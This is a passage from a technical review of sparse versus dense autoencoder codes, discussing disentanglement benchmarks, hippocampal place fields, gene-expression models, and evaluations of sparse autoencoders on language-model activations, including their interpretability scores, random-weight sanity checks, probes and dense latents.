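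Rounding discourages rotation because a rotated code needs more values per latent. Suppose two factors each take the whole numbers from 0 to 9. An aligned code needs ten values per latent. After a 45-degree rotation, one latent encodes the sum of the factors and the other their difference, and each needs 19 values. If only ten were available, some pictures would share a code and be reconstructed less accurately.

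Rounding still allows some mixtures. One latent could hold the first factor and the other the last digit of the sum, which also takes ten values. Together the two latents determine both factors, but the second alone gives no information about either. The decoder has to compute a more complicated function to undo this code. Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest function from an organised code to the data is close to the one that generated the data, and weight decay is meant to push the network towards it.

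Hsu and colleagues' ablations, which removed one ingredient at a time, support this. Average modularity fell from 0.76 to 0.63 without weight decay. It fell to 0.68 when all the latents shared a single list, although sharing did no harm on Shapes3D. Rounding alone thus accounts for well over half of the improvement over the plain autoencoder. The rest is harder to attribute, because they tried weight decay of up to 1 for the quantised autoencoder but only up to 0.1 for the plain one.

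The quantised code also had drawbacks. On Shapes3D, its squared reconstruction error was almost three times that of the plain autoencoder. On MPI3D, its explicitness was lower than the plain code's. Two MPI3D factors, the robot arm's horizontal and vertical positions, take 40 values each, so a single latent with ten values cannot represent either.

Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may suit these datasets too well, since all the factors are discrete and the images contain almost no noise. They also write that they do not understand why it works as well as it does. They had to estimate mutual information differently for continuous and quantised latents, which may weaken the comparison. However, a modularity score based on the random forests gave the same order, with 0.12 for the plain autoencoder, 0.37 for the β-VAE and 0.59 for the quantised one.

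### Later results on the same images

In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024) retrained several of these models on three of the datasets, using a different network. They also introduced FactorQVAE, in which all the latents share one list of 64 values and the loss penalises statistical dependence between latents. The table again gives modularity and explicitness.

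| Data | Plain autoencoder | Quantised autoencoder | FactorQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.99 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Isaac3D | 0.39 / 0.61 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| MPI3D | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.94 |

The quantised autoencoder's lead in modularity is much smaller here and almost disappears on MPI3D. A likely reason is the lack of weight decay. Baykal and colleagues list none in their settings for this model, and its score of 0.71 on Shapes3D is close to the 0.69 that Hsu and colleagues got without weight decay. The scores also have no margins of error, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

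The plain autoencoder's explicitness score of 0.25 on MPI3D is more surprising, because it scored 0.72 in the earlier experiment. It still had the lowest reconstruction error of all the models, so its code probably contained most of the information, but in a form that a linear readout could not use. Whether a plain code is easy to read out therefore depends on the network as well as the loss.

In *Tripod*, Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) added two constraints to quantisation and tested the result on the original four datasets. One constraint makes the latents statistically independent. The other penalises the decoder when one latent changes the effect of another, for example when the latent for shape alters what the latent for position does. An autoencoder could reduce a simple version of this penalty just by stretching its latents, so Tripod corrects for their scale. Modularity averaged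 0.78, only slightly higher than for the quantised autoencoder of 2023, while explicitness averaged 0.90, which was noticeably higher.

*From Core to Detail* (2026) uses an invertible network with a dense code whose coordinates are ordered by how much they vary. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes with five factors, variation dropped sharply after the fifth coordinate in all four training runs. On Shapes3D, which has six factors, it dropped after seven or eight. PCA showed no such drop, and around 200 of its components stood out from the noise on each dataset. A dense nonlinear code can thus roughly indicate the number of factors, but each coordinate could still mix several of them.

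*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) applies a sparsity constraint to the connections between latents and data, and leaves the code dense. In its examples from Shapes3D, changing single latents altered the wall colour, object shape or object colour with little effect on the rest of the picture.

Keeping factors in separate latents also seems to make a code more useful. *DSReg* (2026) compares two methods that learn a code without reconstructing the input. A linear readout recovered the factors about equally well from both codes, but only one kept the factors in separate latents. That code did better on all six tests in which a module used just a few latents, such as editing an image or controlling a simulated system after few examples. Locatello and colleagues had found no reliable benefit for classifiers, but a classifier can combine all the latents, so rotating the code hurts it less.

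### What a sparse autoencoder would need on these images

None of these models limits how many latents an image can activate, so none is an SAE. The experiments therefore show that a code can be much more modular than a plain autoencoder's without being sparse, but they don't compare such codes with sparse ones.

With the 12 latents that Hsu and colleagues allowed for Shapes3D, an SAE would probably do badly, because all six factors are present in every picture. With a wider code of 57 latents, an SAE could instead give each value of each factor its own latent, such as "red wall" or "small object", with six active for each picture. Every latent would carry information about only one factor, so the code would be perfectly modular, and a linear readout could recover all six factors. But the code would score poorly on compactness, because a factor with ten values would occupy ten latents.

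Comparing the SAE with a plain autoencoder of equal width could therefore put the SAE at a disadvantage, and a comparison at different widths would need a plain autoencoder with 57 latents as a control. A wide SAE might also combine two factors in one latent, such as "red wall and blue floor".

### Place fields in simulated navigation

In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) compared dense and sparse codes directly. They wanted to explain place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular place. They took 10,000 colour images at random positions and viewing angles in each of four arenas in Animal-AI, a simulated environment for testing artificial agents, and trained separate autoencoders on each arena's images.

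The dense and sparse autoencoders had the same architecture, with 1,000 ReLU latents for images of 21,168 numbers. Both codes were therefore undercomplete. For a batch of $N$ images and $m$ latents, let $Z$ be the matrix with one code per row. The loss was

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\|X - \hat{X}\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{Nm}\,\|I - Z^\top Z\|_F ,$$

with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ for the sparse version and $\lambda = 0$ for the dense one. The second term measures how far $Z^\top Z$ is from the identity matrix. Outside the diagonal, each entry of $Z^\top Z$ multiplies the values of two latents for every image and adds up the products. ReLU latents are never negative, so this sum can only be zero if no image activates both latents. On the diagonal, the term pushes all latents towards the same total activity, which helps to prevent dead ones. Amil and colleagues found this more reliable than an L1 penalty.

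Many latents in the dense autoencoders were active almost everywhere in the arena, while most in the sparse ones were active in only one or two places. A linear readout recovered position equally well from both codes, so the sparse code held no more information about position, but its individual latents revealed more of it.

Sparse autoencoders trained in one arena developed similar place fields when tested in the others, so the latents had not just memorised particular places. When Amil and colleagues set one sparse latent to its highest value and all the others to zero, the decoder produced images that strongly resembled the training images. This test suits sparse autoencoders, because a code with one active latent is much closer to the codes their decoders receive in training than to those a dense autoencoder's decoder receives.

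A second experiment used sounds with frequencies from 10 to 80 Hz. Each sparse latent responded to a narrow band of frequencies, while the dense latents did not. When most of the training sounds were near 45 Hz, most of the latents responded to frequencies near 45 Hz too. The sparse code divided a single continuous factor into bands according to how often each frequency occurred. A person can easily label these bands, but the boundaries between them come from the training data.

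In a test with agents that learned to solve tasks in the arenas, neither code was consistently better. The sparse code led to higher rewards in one task and similar rewards in another, and appeared to do worse in the remaining two.

### Scores that reward localised activity

Amil and colleagues made the comparison fairer by using codes of equal width and stopping training at the same reconstruction error, so the sparse code did not look better merely because its reconstructions were worse. But they tested only one nonzero penalty strength, and their scores favour localised activity over other kinds of interpretable latents.

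They measured spatial information with a formula from neuroscience. Let $p(r)$ be the share of images taken at location $r$, $\nu(r)$ a latent's average activity there, and $\bar{\nu}$ its average activity overall. Then

$$\mathrm{SI} = \sum_r p(r)\,\frac{\nu(r)}{\bar{\nu}}\,\log_2\frac{\nu(r)}{\bar{\nu}} .$$

The sparse latents scored significantly higher on average. However, two idealised latents in a square arena illustrate what raises this score. One is active only in a square covering a sixteenth of the floor, and the other rises steadily from 0 at the western wall to 1 at the eastern wall.

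| | Active in one small square | Follows east–west position |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial information | 4 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Place fields | 1 | 0 |
| Modularity, with east–west and north–south as factors | 0 | 1 |

The second latent gives the exact east–west position for every image, yet its spatial information is less than a tenth of the first latent's. It also has no place field by the study's definition, because its activity exceeds 20 per cent of the maximum across 80 per cent of the arena, and the definition requires this region to cover between 3 and 50 per cent.

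Modularity reverses the ranking. The localised latent scores 0 because it carries equal information about both coordinates, even though its meaning is clear to a person. Each score therefore penalises a kind of latent that a person could easily read.

A latent that varied only with the camera's direction would be active all over the arena, so Amil and colleagues would count it as having no spatial meaning. The dense latents may have mixed several factors, as the theory of rotated codes predicts, but broad activity alone does not show this. Amil and colleagues did not measure how closely single latents varied with direction or either coordinate.

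### A sparse autoencoder on simulated gene data

An SAE can also take another model's latents as input. In *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, Schuster (2024) tested whether this makes the latents of gene activity models easier to interpret.

The larger of two simulations had 20,000 genes controlled by 100 hidden programs, which stand for biological processes. It produced each cell in three steps:

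1. Draw an original activity for each program and add a shift that depends on the laboratory batch.
2. Switch each program on or off according to the cell's type, which gives its final activity. There were 40 cell types, each with about 30 per cent of the programs on.
3. Set each gene's activity to the sum of the final activities of about ten programs.

Autoencoders then compressed the 20,000 genes into between 20 and 1,000 latents. A linear readout of these codes recovered the programs' final activities best and their original activities worst. Schuster also trained SAEs on the codes of an autoencoder with 150 latents and looked for the SAE latent that correlated most strongly with each hidden quantity. The table compares these correlations with those of PCA and ICA, neither of which limits the number of active latents.

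| Quantity | PCA | ICA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final program activity | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Activity after batch shift only | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Original program activity | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Batch shift | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.65 |

Schuster concludes that the SAE had no significant advantage over these simpler methods in recovering known variables. For the effect of cell type, the correlations were −0.12, 0.02 and −0.54, and it is unclear how to interpret a negative best match. The comparison favored the SAEs, because their thousands of latents gave them many more chances of a good match than PCA or ICA had. It did not include the autoencoder's own individual latents, so it does not show how much the SAE improved on them.

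Schuster also tested whether SAE latents revealed which genes each program controls. He linked each latent to the genes whose similarity to it exceeded a cut-off, then compared these genes with those of the best-matching program. The linked genes included 75 to 95 per cent of the program's genes on average, depending on the cut-off. But linking a latent to many wrong genes does not lower this figure. At the lowest cut-off, latents were linked to about four in five of all genes on average, so a random set of that size would include about 80 per cent of any program's genes.

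### The same method on bone marrow cells

For real data, Schuster used an existing model called multiDGD, which represents each of 69,249 human bone marrow cells with 20 latents. The SAE had 10,000 latents, of which 5,318 were ever active. Of these, 908 were "local", meaning significantly more active in one cell type than in all the others.

Some of the local latents distinguished cells of the same type. One was most active in certain young B cells, a kind of immune cell, whose predicted gene activity suggested a response to the signalling protein interferon beta. Another was most active in B cells with more tightly packed DNA, a sign of ageing, although it was strongly active in only 35 cells. According to Schuster, such small groups could not be distinguished in the original code, and a conventional analysis of that code would miss many of the rarer latents.

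Another latent, number 2306, became more active as stem cells developed into red blood cells. When Schuster set it to its maximum in immature red blood cells, multiDGD predicted changes in genes for transporting oxygen and carbon dioxide. This matches what red blood cells do, but it is not an independent discovery, because Schuster had searched for latents that rose during this development and, from the 44 found, chose the one that moved stem cells furthest towards mature red blood cells.

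The results show that directions in the 20-latent code can have a biological meaning that no single latent was known to have. An SAE can't add information that the original code lacked, but it can reveal directions that nobody would have thought to examine.

It is doubtful that sparsity selected these directions. Each cell activated 186 SAE latents on average, more than nine times the number of inputs (20). With 20 inputs, Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness condition can hold for at most ten active latents, so many different codes could have reconstructed the cells equally well. Training with three random seeds gave similar numbers of active and local latents, but this doesn't show that the latents themselves were the same.

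Schuster also automated the labelling of latents with the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. The procedure compared cells in which a latent was most active with cells in which it was off, then searched for catalogue terms that fitted the difference in gene activity. It found at least one term for 82 per cent of active latents, but these latents averaged 96 terms each, and some had hundreds. Many terms overlap, so a long list may still describe one process, but it is weak evidence that a latent has a single meaning. The procedure also tested at least 2,499 terms per latent and kept those with a p-value below 0.01, so about 25 terms per latent could be chance matches.

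A second SAE, trained on Geneformer, a larger model with 896 latents, yielded all the same terms and 97 more. Yet when Schuster paired the latents of the two SAEs as closely as possible by their terms, the average similarity was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two codes therefore had similar coverage of the catalogue but divided the biology differently. Labelling random directions in the original codes by the same procedure would show how many of the terms depend on the directions the SAEs learned.

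## Sparse and non-sparse codes of language-model activations

Researchers studying language models have often used the same procedure to score the interpretability of SAE latents, random directions, neurons, principal components and independent components. They seldom include a plain autoencoder, because one as wide as an SAE can simply copy the activations.

ReLU latents make copying only slightly harder, because the autoencoder can use one latent for the positive part of each coordinate of the activation $x$ and another for the negative part:

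$$x_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the residual stream (the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to) has 512 coordinates. So 1,024 latents are enough for a perfect copy, with about half of them active on every token. The axes are free too, because for any rotation $Q$

$$x = Q^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Qx) - Q^\top\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-Qx).$$

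Without a sparsity penalty, a random set of perpendicular axes therefore has the lowest possible loss. Scoring random directions, with their negative values set to zero, approximates scoring a plain autoencoder of this width and requires no training. Principal components can stand in for a narrower autoencoder, since a linear autoencoder finds the same subspace. Independent components show how far non-Gaussian data can determine the axes without a limit on the number of active latents.

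### A test with the penalty set to zero

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* includes one direct test of a wide autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. The team gave Pythia-410M sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. Each sentence stops before the recipient's name, so the next word should be "Bob". In a second version of each sentence, they replaced Bob with another name, such as Vanessa.

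They encoded the model's activations for both versions and copied latent values from the second run into the first, starting with the latents that had the most effect. After each change, they measured how far the model's predictions were from its predictions for the second version. Changing a few SAE latents brought the predictions closer than changing the same number of principal components. An autoencoder trained with the penalty set to zero did not have this advantage.

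This suggests that the sparsity penalty, rather than autoencoder training itself, gathers the relevant information into a few latents. If the axes are arbitrary, a change along one meaningful direction slightly alters nearly every latent, so an experimenter has to edit many of them. But the team did not score how readable the zero-penalty latents were, so the test shows only that information about the name was more spread out. Stronger penalties also made the reconstruction worse, which limited how close the edited predictions could get to the target.

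### SAE latents compared with other directions

The paper's main experiment compared the interpretability of SAE latents with that of other directions, but it did not include a plain autoencoder. The team trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-70M and scored 150 latents or directions per method in each layer. GPT-4 wrote a description of each one from five strongly activating text fragments, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

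In the early layers, SAE latents scored far higher than the model's own coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components. By layer 4 they were only about as good as independent components, and in layer 5, the last, they had almost no advantage. The team suggests that late latents may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not given.

The scores were modest even in the early layers. The first five SAE latents in layer 1 averaged 0.31. One, which GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, supposedly for actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11.

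SAEs with fewer latents than activation dimensions scored about as well per latent as wider ones, so the lead did not depend on a wide code. The narrower SAEs did reconstruct the activations less accurately. This suggests that the sparsity penalty makes the latents interpretable, while width determines how much of the activation they can account for.

### Directions and thresholds

An SAE latent has a different direction from a principal component, and it also has a threshold. The encoder's offset is nearly always negative, so the latent stays off until the activation extends far enough along its direction. The threshold removes weak, noisy responses and could by itself make a latent easier to describe.

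To test this, the team also made the other methods sparse. On each token they kept only the $K$ largest principal or independent components, with $K$ equal to the average number of active latents in an SAE. This accounted for no more than a small part of the SAE's lead. In preliminary experiments on the neurons of one layer, they also removed the offset from the SAE latents, which still beat neurons and random directions. Adding a similar threshold to neurons or random directions made no noticeable difference. So the directions themselves have to suit a sparse code, and making arbitrary directions sparse afterwards is not enough.

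In the preliminary experiments, the results also depended on the scoring method. In layer 2 of the residual stream, SAE latents at first scored no better on average than the model's own coordinates. Some coordinates, for example, stay high throughout a passage full of numbers, so the description "numeric values" separates such passages from random ones even if it doesn't predict how the activation varies within a passage. When the team scored strongly activating and random fragments separately, the SAE latents scored higher than the coordinates on both.

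### Larger autoencoders

These experiments used a very small model and are now mainly of historical interest. Templeton and colleagues made a similar comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, between 100 random neurons and 100 random latents from an SAE with about a million latents. Claude 3 Opus wrote the descriptions and predicted the activations from them. The SAE latents were significantly more interpretable on average. They were also mostly different from the neurons, as 82 per cent of the latents tested had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

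Some latents in the larger model responded to quite abstract concepts. One was active on misspelt variable names in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues raised its activation to three times its normal maximum, the model reported an error in code that had none.

The set of latents was far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the SAE with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. The comparison between latents and neurons also can't show how much of the latents' advantage a well-chosen set of non-sparse directions would have shared.

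### Readable latents in untrained models

An SAE can produce readable latents even when the language model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then judged whether highlighted tokens in new texts activated them. The scores for these judgments were similar for trained and random models. They fell to about chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token had a new random vector.

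A likely explanation is that text is sparse before any model processes it. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the few factors present, such as particular words, and $D$ holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

An SAE may still find the sparse factors, since only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a small random network with nonlinear layers. Their toy examples suggest that random networks can also increase sparsity, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

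Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the latents of trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In random models, latents in every layer tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect of latents for more abstract concepts. The description scores did not reflect this difference because a description like "the word *bridge*" is at least as easy to test as one like "references to infrastructure".

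These results are consistent with the claim that a person can read an SAE's latents, but they undermine the inference that a readable latent reflects something the model has learned. A high score may mean only that the input text has recognisable parts.

### Random weights in the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model unchanged. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token, on Gemma-2-2B. One version kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. Another kept the encoder directions fixed at random values, so training could adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. A third version trained the decoder directions but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

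The table gives results for the BatchTopK design. Concept detection is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where chance is 0.5. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

| | Fully trained | Decoder nearly fixed | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
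| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The SAE with a nearly fixed decoder also had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't prove that an SAE has found meaningful features.

However, their word for these results, "match", is too strong. Across three layers of two language models, the fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons with restricted ones. They were also significantly better at concept detection in 21 comparisons and at editing in 20.

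The nearly fixed decoder can also turn its random starting directions substantially toward real features. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, or 0.31 under the tightest limit that Korznikov and colleagues tried, a cosine of 0.95. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so such a latent would be far more sensitive to the feature than a random one.

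The SAE with the fixed encoder is the best test of random latents, because the encoder decides when each latent is active. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, where guessing would score 0.5. This agrees with the earlier finding that thresholds do little to make random directions interpretable. Learned encoder directions seem to matter for interpretability, while the decoder directions can be quite far from ideal.

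All of these SAEs were sparse, so the experiment doesn't test what happens without sparsity. It measures how much training a sparse code needs to do well on standard tests, and some of them require surprisingly little.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK recovered three). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the data contained enough information to identify the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common features. TopK did not show the same advantage on Gemma-2-2B, where its restricted versions again came close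 to the fully trained one.

### Latents that depend on the random seed

If SAE latents corresponded to the model's own features, two training runs should produce the same latents. Nelson and colleagues found only partial agreement between runs on Pythia-160M. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose with a similar conclusion, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

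One possible reason is that training stops improving the reconstruction before the latents have moved far. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, the reconstruction explained 80 per cent of the variance after a twentieth of the training and 86 per cent at the end. Most decoder directions were still close to their random starting points. Two runs with different starting points would then keep different latents.

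This can't fully account for every SAE. If two latents from different runs each kept a cosine of 0.8 with unrelated starting points and turned towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be only $0.6^2 = 0.36$. The matched decoder directions in Nelson and colleagues' SAEs had an average cosine of 0.81, so they must have moved considerably further from their starting points.

A sparse code is still much more reproducible than a plain linear one, whose rotation is arbitrary. Agreement between runs may also help identify interpretable latents. In preliminary experiments on Pythia-70M, latents that different SAEs had learned almost identically scored better than the rest. Many had simple meanings, such as the indefinite article "a", so this filter probably favours common concepts.

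There may be no single correct sparse code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports that reconstruction worsened steadily as the sparsity penalty increased, with no bend in the curve to indicate a natural number of active latents.

### Probes on the original activations

Someone who already knows which concept to look for can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE latents are better inputs for a probe than the activations themselves. It is one of the two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines.

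The study used activations from Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page. The SAE probes were logistic regressions trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baseline probes used the original activations, with methods ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

To make the comparison fair, they selected the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on new examples. With plenty of balanced data, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average accuracy fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also did not help on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes did no better when some training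 labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language.

The results are further evidence that a dense code can be highly explicit even if its individual coordinates have no clear meaning. An SAE usually loses some information, so it could help here only if a few well-chosen latents kept the probe from fitting irrelevant patterns. This benefit did not appear.

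Sparsity seemed to reduce what a probe could recover. Among SAEs of the same width, probes performed better on those with more active latents. Width made little difference.

SAE latents can still help a person understand a probe. One probe used eight selected latents to detect whether a text mentions a living room. One of these latents responded to living rooms, and another to objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model then ranked the latents by relevance, and a probe using only the top one generalised better to altered texts than the probe using all eight. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines gave many of the same insights, including signs of mislabelled data. Neither result tests whether SAE latents can help people discover concepts that nobody has named.

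### Do the scores favour rarely active latents?

Many interpretability tests are based on whether a given text activates a latent. A latent that responds only to chess openings is easy to test this way because the texts that activate it share an obvious subject that random texts almost never have. A latent that is active on a large share of all text lacks this contrast between activating texts and random ones.

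The difference is large. In the odd-one-out test by Paulo and Belrose, each text had 32 tokens, and the SAEs they trained had 32 active latents out of about 32,000, so the average latent was active on 0.1 per cent of tokens. If activity were independent from token to token, such a latent would be active somewhere in only 3 per cent of texts. A latent active on 10 per cent of tokens would be off throughout only 3 per cent of texts:

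$$1 - 0.999^{32} \approx 0.03, \qquad 0.9^{32} \approx 0.03 .$$

A latent in a plain autoencoder may be active on half of all tokens, so practically every text would activate it. A low score on this kind of test could therefore be due to the test rather than the latent.

Paulo and Belrose removed a different source of error by not using written descriptions. About a third of the latents they tested had accuracies above 80 per cent, and only one in seven was below 30 per cent. But they tested no neurons, random directions or dense codes, and didn't examine how scores varied with frequency. Their work shows that people can recognise what many sparse latents respond to, but not that sparsity is necessary.

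It also suggests that automated scores based on highlighted tokens are more trustworthy than scores based on whether a whole text activates the latent. Across 105 latents, human accuracy had a correlation of 0.77 with the first kind, which Heap and colleagues used, but only 0.48 with the second, which Korznikov and colleagues used. A person might therefore notice differences that aren't reflected in the close scores of 0.88 and 0.90 that Korznikov and colleagues found.

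Low frequency can also reduce the scores of sparse latents. When scoring uses only a few random fragments, a rare latent may hardly activate in them, which leaves little activity for a description to predict. In the experiments on Pythia-70M, all scores were lower on random fragments, but SAE latents still scored higher than the other directions, especially in early layers. Equally sparse principal components also scored lower than SAE latents, so frequency is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It may well explain part of it, and comparing latents with other directions of similar frequency would help show how much.

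### Readable latents and useful latents

Even an accurate interpretability score does little to predict whether a latent is useful for controlling a model. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels. They scored how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, then steered the models' writing towards a concept by adding latents' decoder directions to the models' activations. A language model judged whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

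The two rankings of the SAEs had a Kendall correlation of 0.30, so they agreed on about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active latents, and close to zero or slightly negative among those with 520 or more. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, and the correlation was statistically significant only at the sparsest level. When Wang and colleagues selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-word predictions, steering improved considerably but no longer correlated with interpretability.

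Another test is whether a latent carries information about a given task. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, examined the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M on film reviews labelled positive or negative. With thousands of latents, some will match the labels by chance. Enkhbayar therefore gave each latent an artificial copy, called a knockoff, with the same correlations with the other latents but no additional information about the labels. A classifier received both, and a latent passed if its weight was clearly larger than its copy's.

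Of the 512 latents, 129 passed at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to 10 per cent. The other three quarters are not necessarily noise or spurious correlations, as Enkhbayar describes them, because a latent that responds to French place names would fail a test about film reviews and still have a clear meaning. The false-discovery limit is approximate, because the method treats the latents as Gaussian, while SAE latents are often exactly zero.

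Seven of the ten latents with the strongest results in the test were active on more than half the reviews, so a search restricted to rare latents would have missed most of the best predictors.

A latent may also predict an outcome without causing it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE latents that predict when Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. Many of these latents also followed the topic, the prompt's format or the letter of the correct option. The researchers removed the most suspicious latents and altered the rest. Altering them on the tokens of the question or the options changed the model's preferences more than altering random active latents did. Still, the model seldom switched to the right answer, and the direction of the effect often changed when the researchers reworded the prompt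 or reordered the options.

### SAE latents that are active much of the time

Some latents in a trained SAE are active on a large share of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mostly in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They found that these latents reflect something in the model, even though they look like failures of the sparsity constraint.

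To show that dense latents are not merely a by-product of training, Sun and colleagues removed the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned hardly any dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparse latents had no such effect. If dense latents were only a by-product, new ones should have appeared in both cases.

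Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens came in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. In each pair, one latent covers the positive half of a line and the other covers the negative half. A plain ReLU autoencoder can copy a coordinate in the same way. The SAE apparently represents a few dense quantities this way and the rest of the activation sparsely.

Some dense latents are easy to interpret once a person knows what to measure. One group, in the early layers, tracks the token's distance from the start of the sentence or paragraph. This information is relevant at every token, so a latent that encodes it would usually be active. Another group, near the output, makes words with a certain first letter more or less likely. One latent in this group was active on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 words it affected most began with R. Someone who looked only at the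 texts that activate it might not see any pattern.

Others affect how spread out the model's next-word predictions are. When Sun and colleagues removed the direction of one such pair, the predictions became less spread out. These latents have a clear function, although their activity on individual words is hard to explain.

Another group of latents, in the middle layers, may have no fixed meaning. One pair of opposite latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with several such pairs and used a language model to judge which side of the pair the new text resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the judgement was uncertain in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the language model was given examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 per cent when the examples came from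 other texts. The latents may track whichever topic is current, in which case no single description would work for every text, but Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

Some dense latents are therefore meaningful, but Sun and colleagues found them in codes where most other latents are sparse. A plain autoencoder could encode the same quantities along arbitrary axes, in which case each latent would mix position in the sentence with confidence and many other quantities.

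*Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (2025) describes an SAE with its sparse layer between narrower, non-sparse layers, and reports that its latents are at least as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE. The encoder and decoder can thus be more complex without making the sparse latents harder to interpret. But the interpretable latents come from the sparse layer, so the result doesn't show that the non-sparse layers are interpretable.

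## Autoencoders whose codes are text or curved surfaces

The code of a sparse autoencoder is a list of numbers, and someone has to work out what each number stands for. Two designs from 2026 drop the assumption that each latent stands for one concept. The code of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a short English text. A bilinear autoencoder's latents are still numbers, but each can respond to a curved shape in the activations instead of a single direction.

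### A text as the code

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which were developed at Anthropic to read the activations of its Claude models. The encoder, called the verbalizer, starts as a copy of the language model under study. A fixed prompt asks it to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets of text. The decoder, called the reconstructor, is a second copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a final linear step turns its activation at the last token into a reconstruction of the original activation.

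The loss is again the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim f(x)}\,\|x - g(z)\|_2^2 .$$

Here $x$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text that the verbalizer $f$ wrote for it, and $g$ is the reconstructor. The second average is necessary because the verbalizer's output is partly random, so the text for the same activation can vary.

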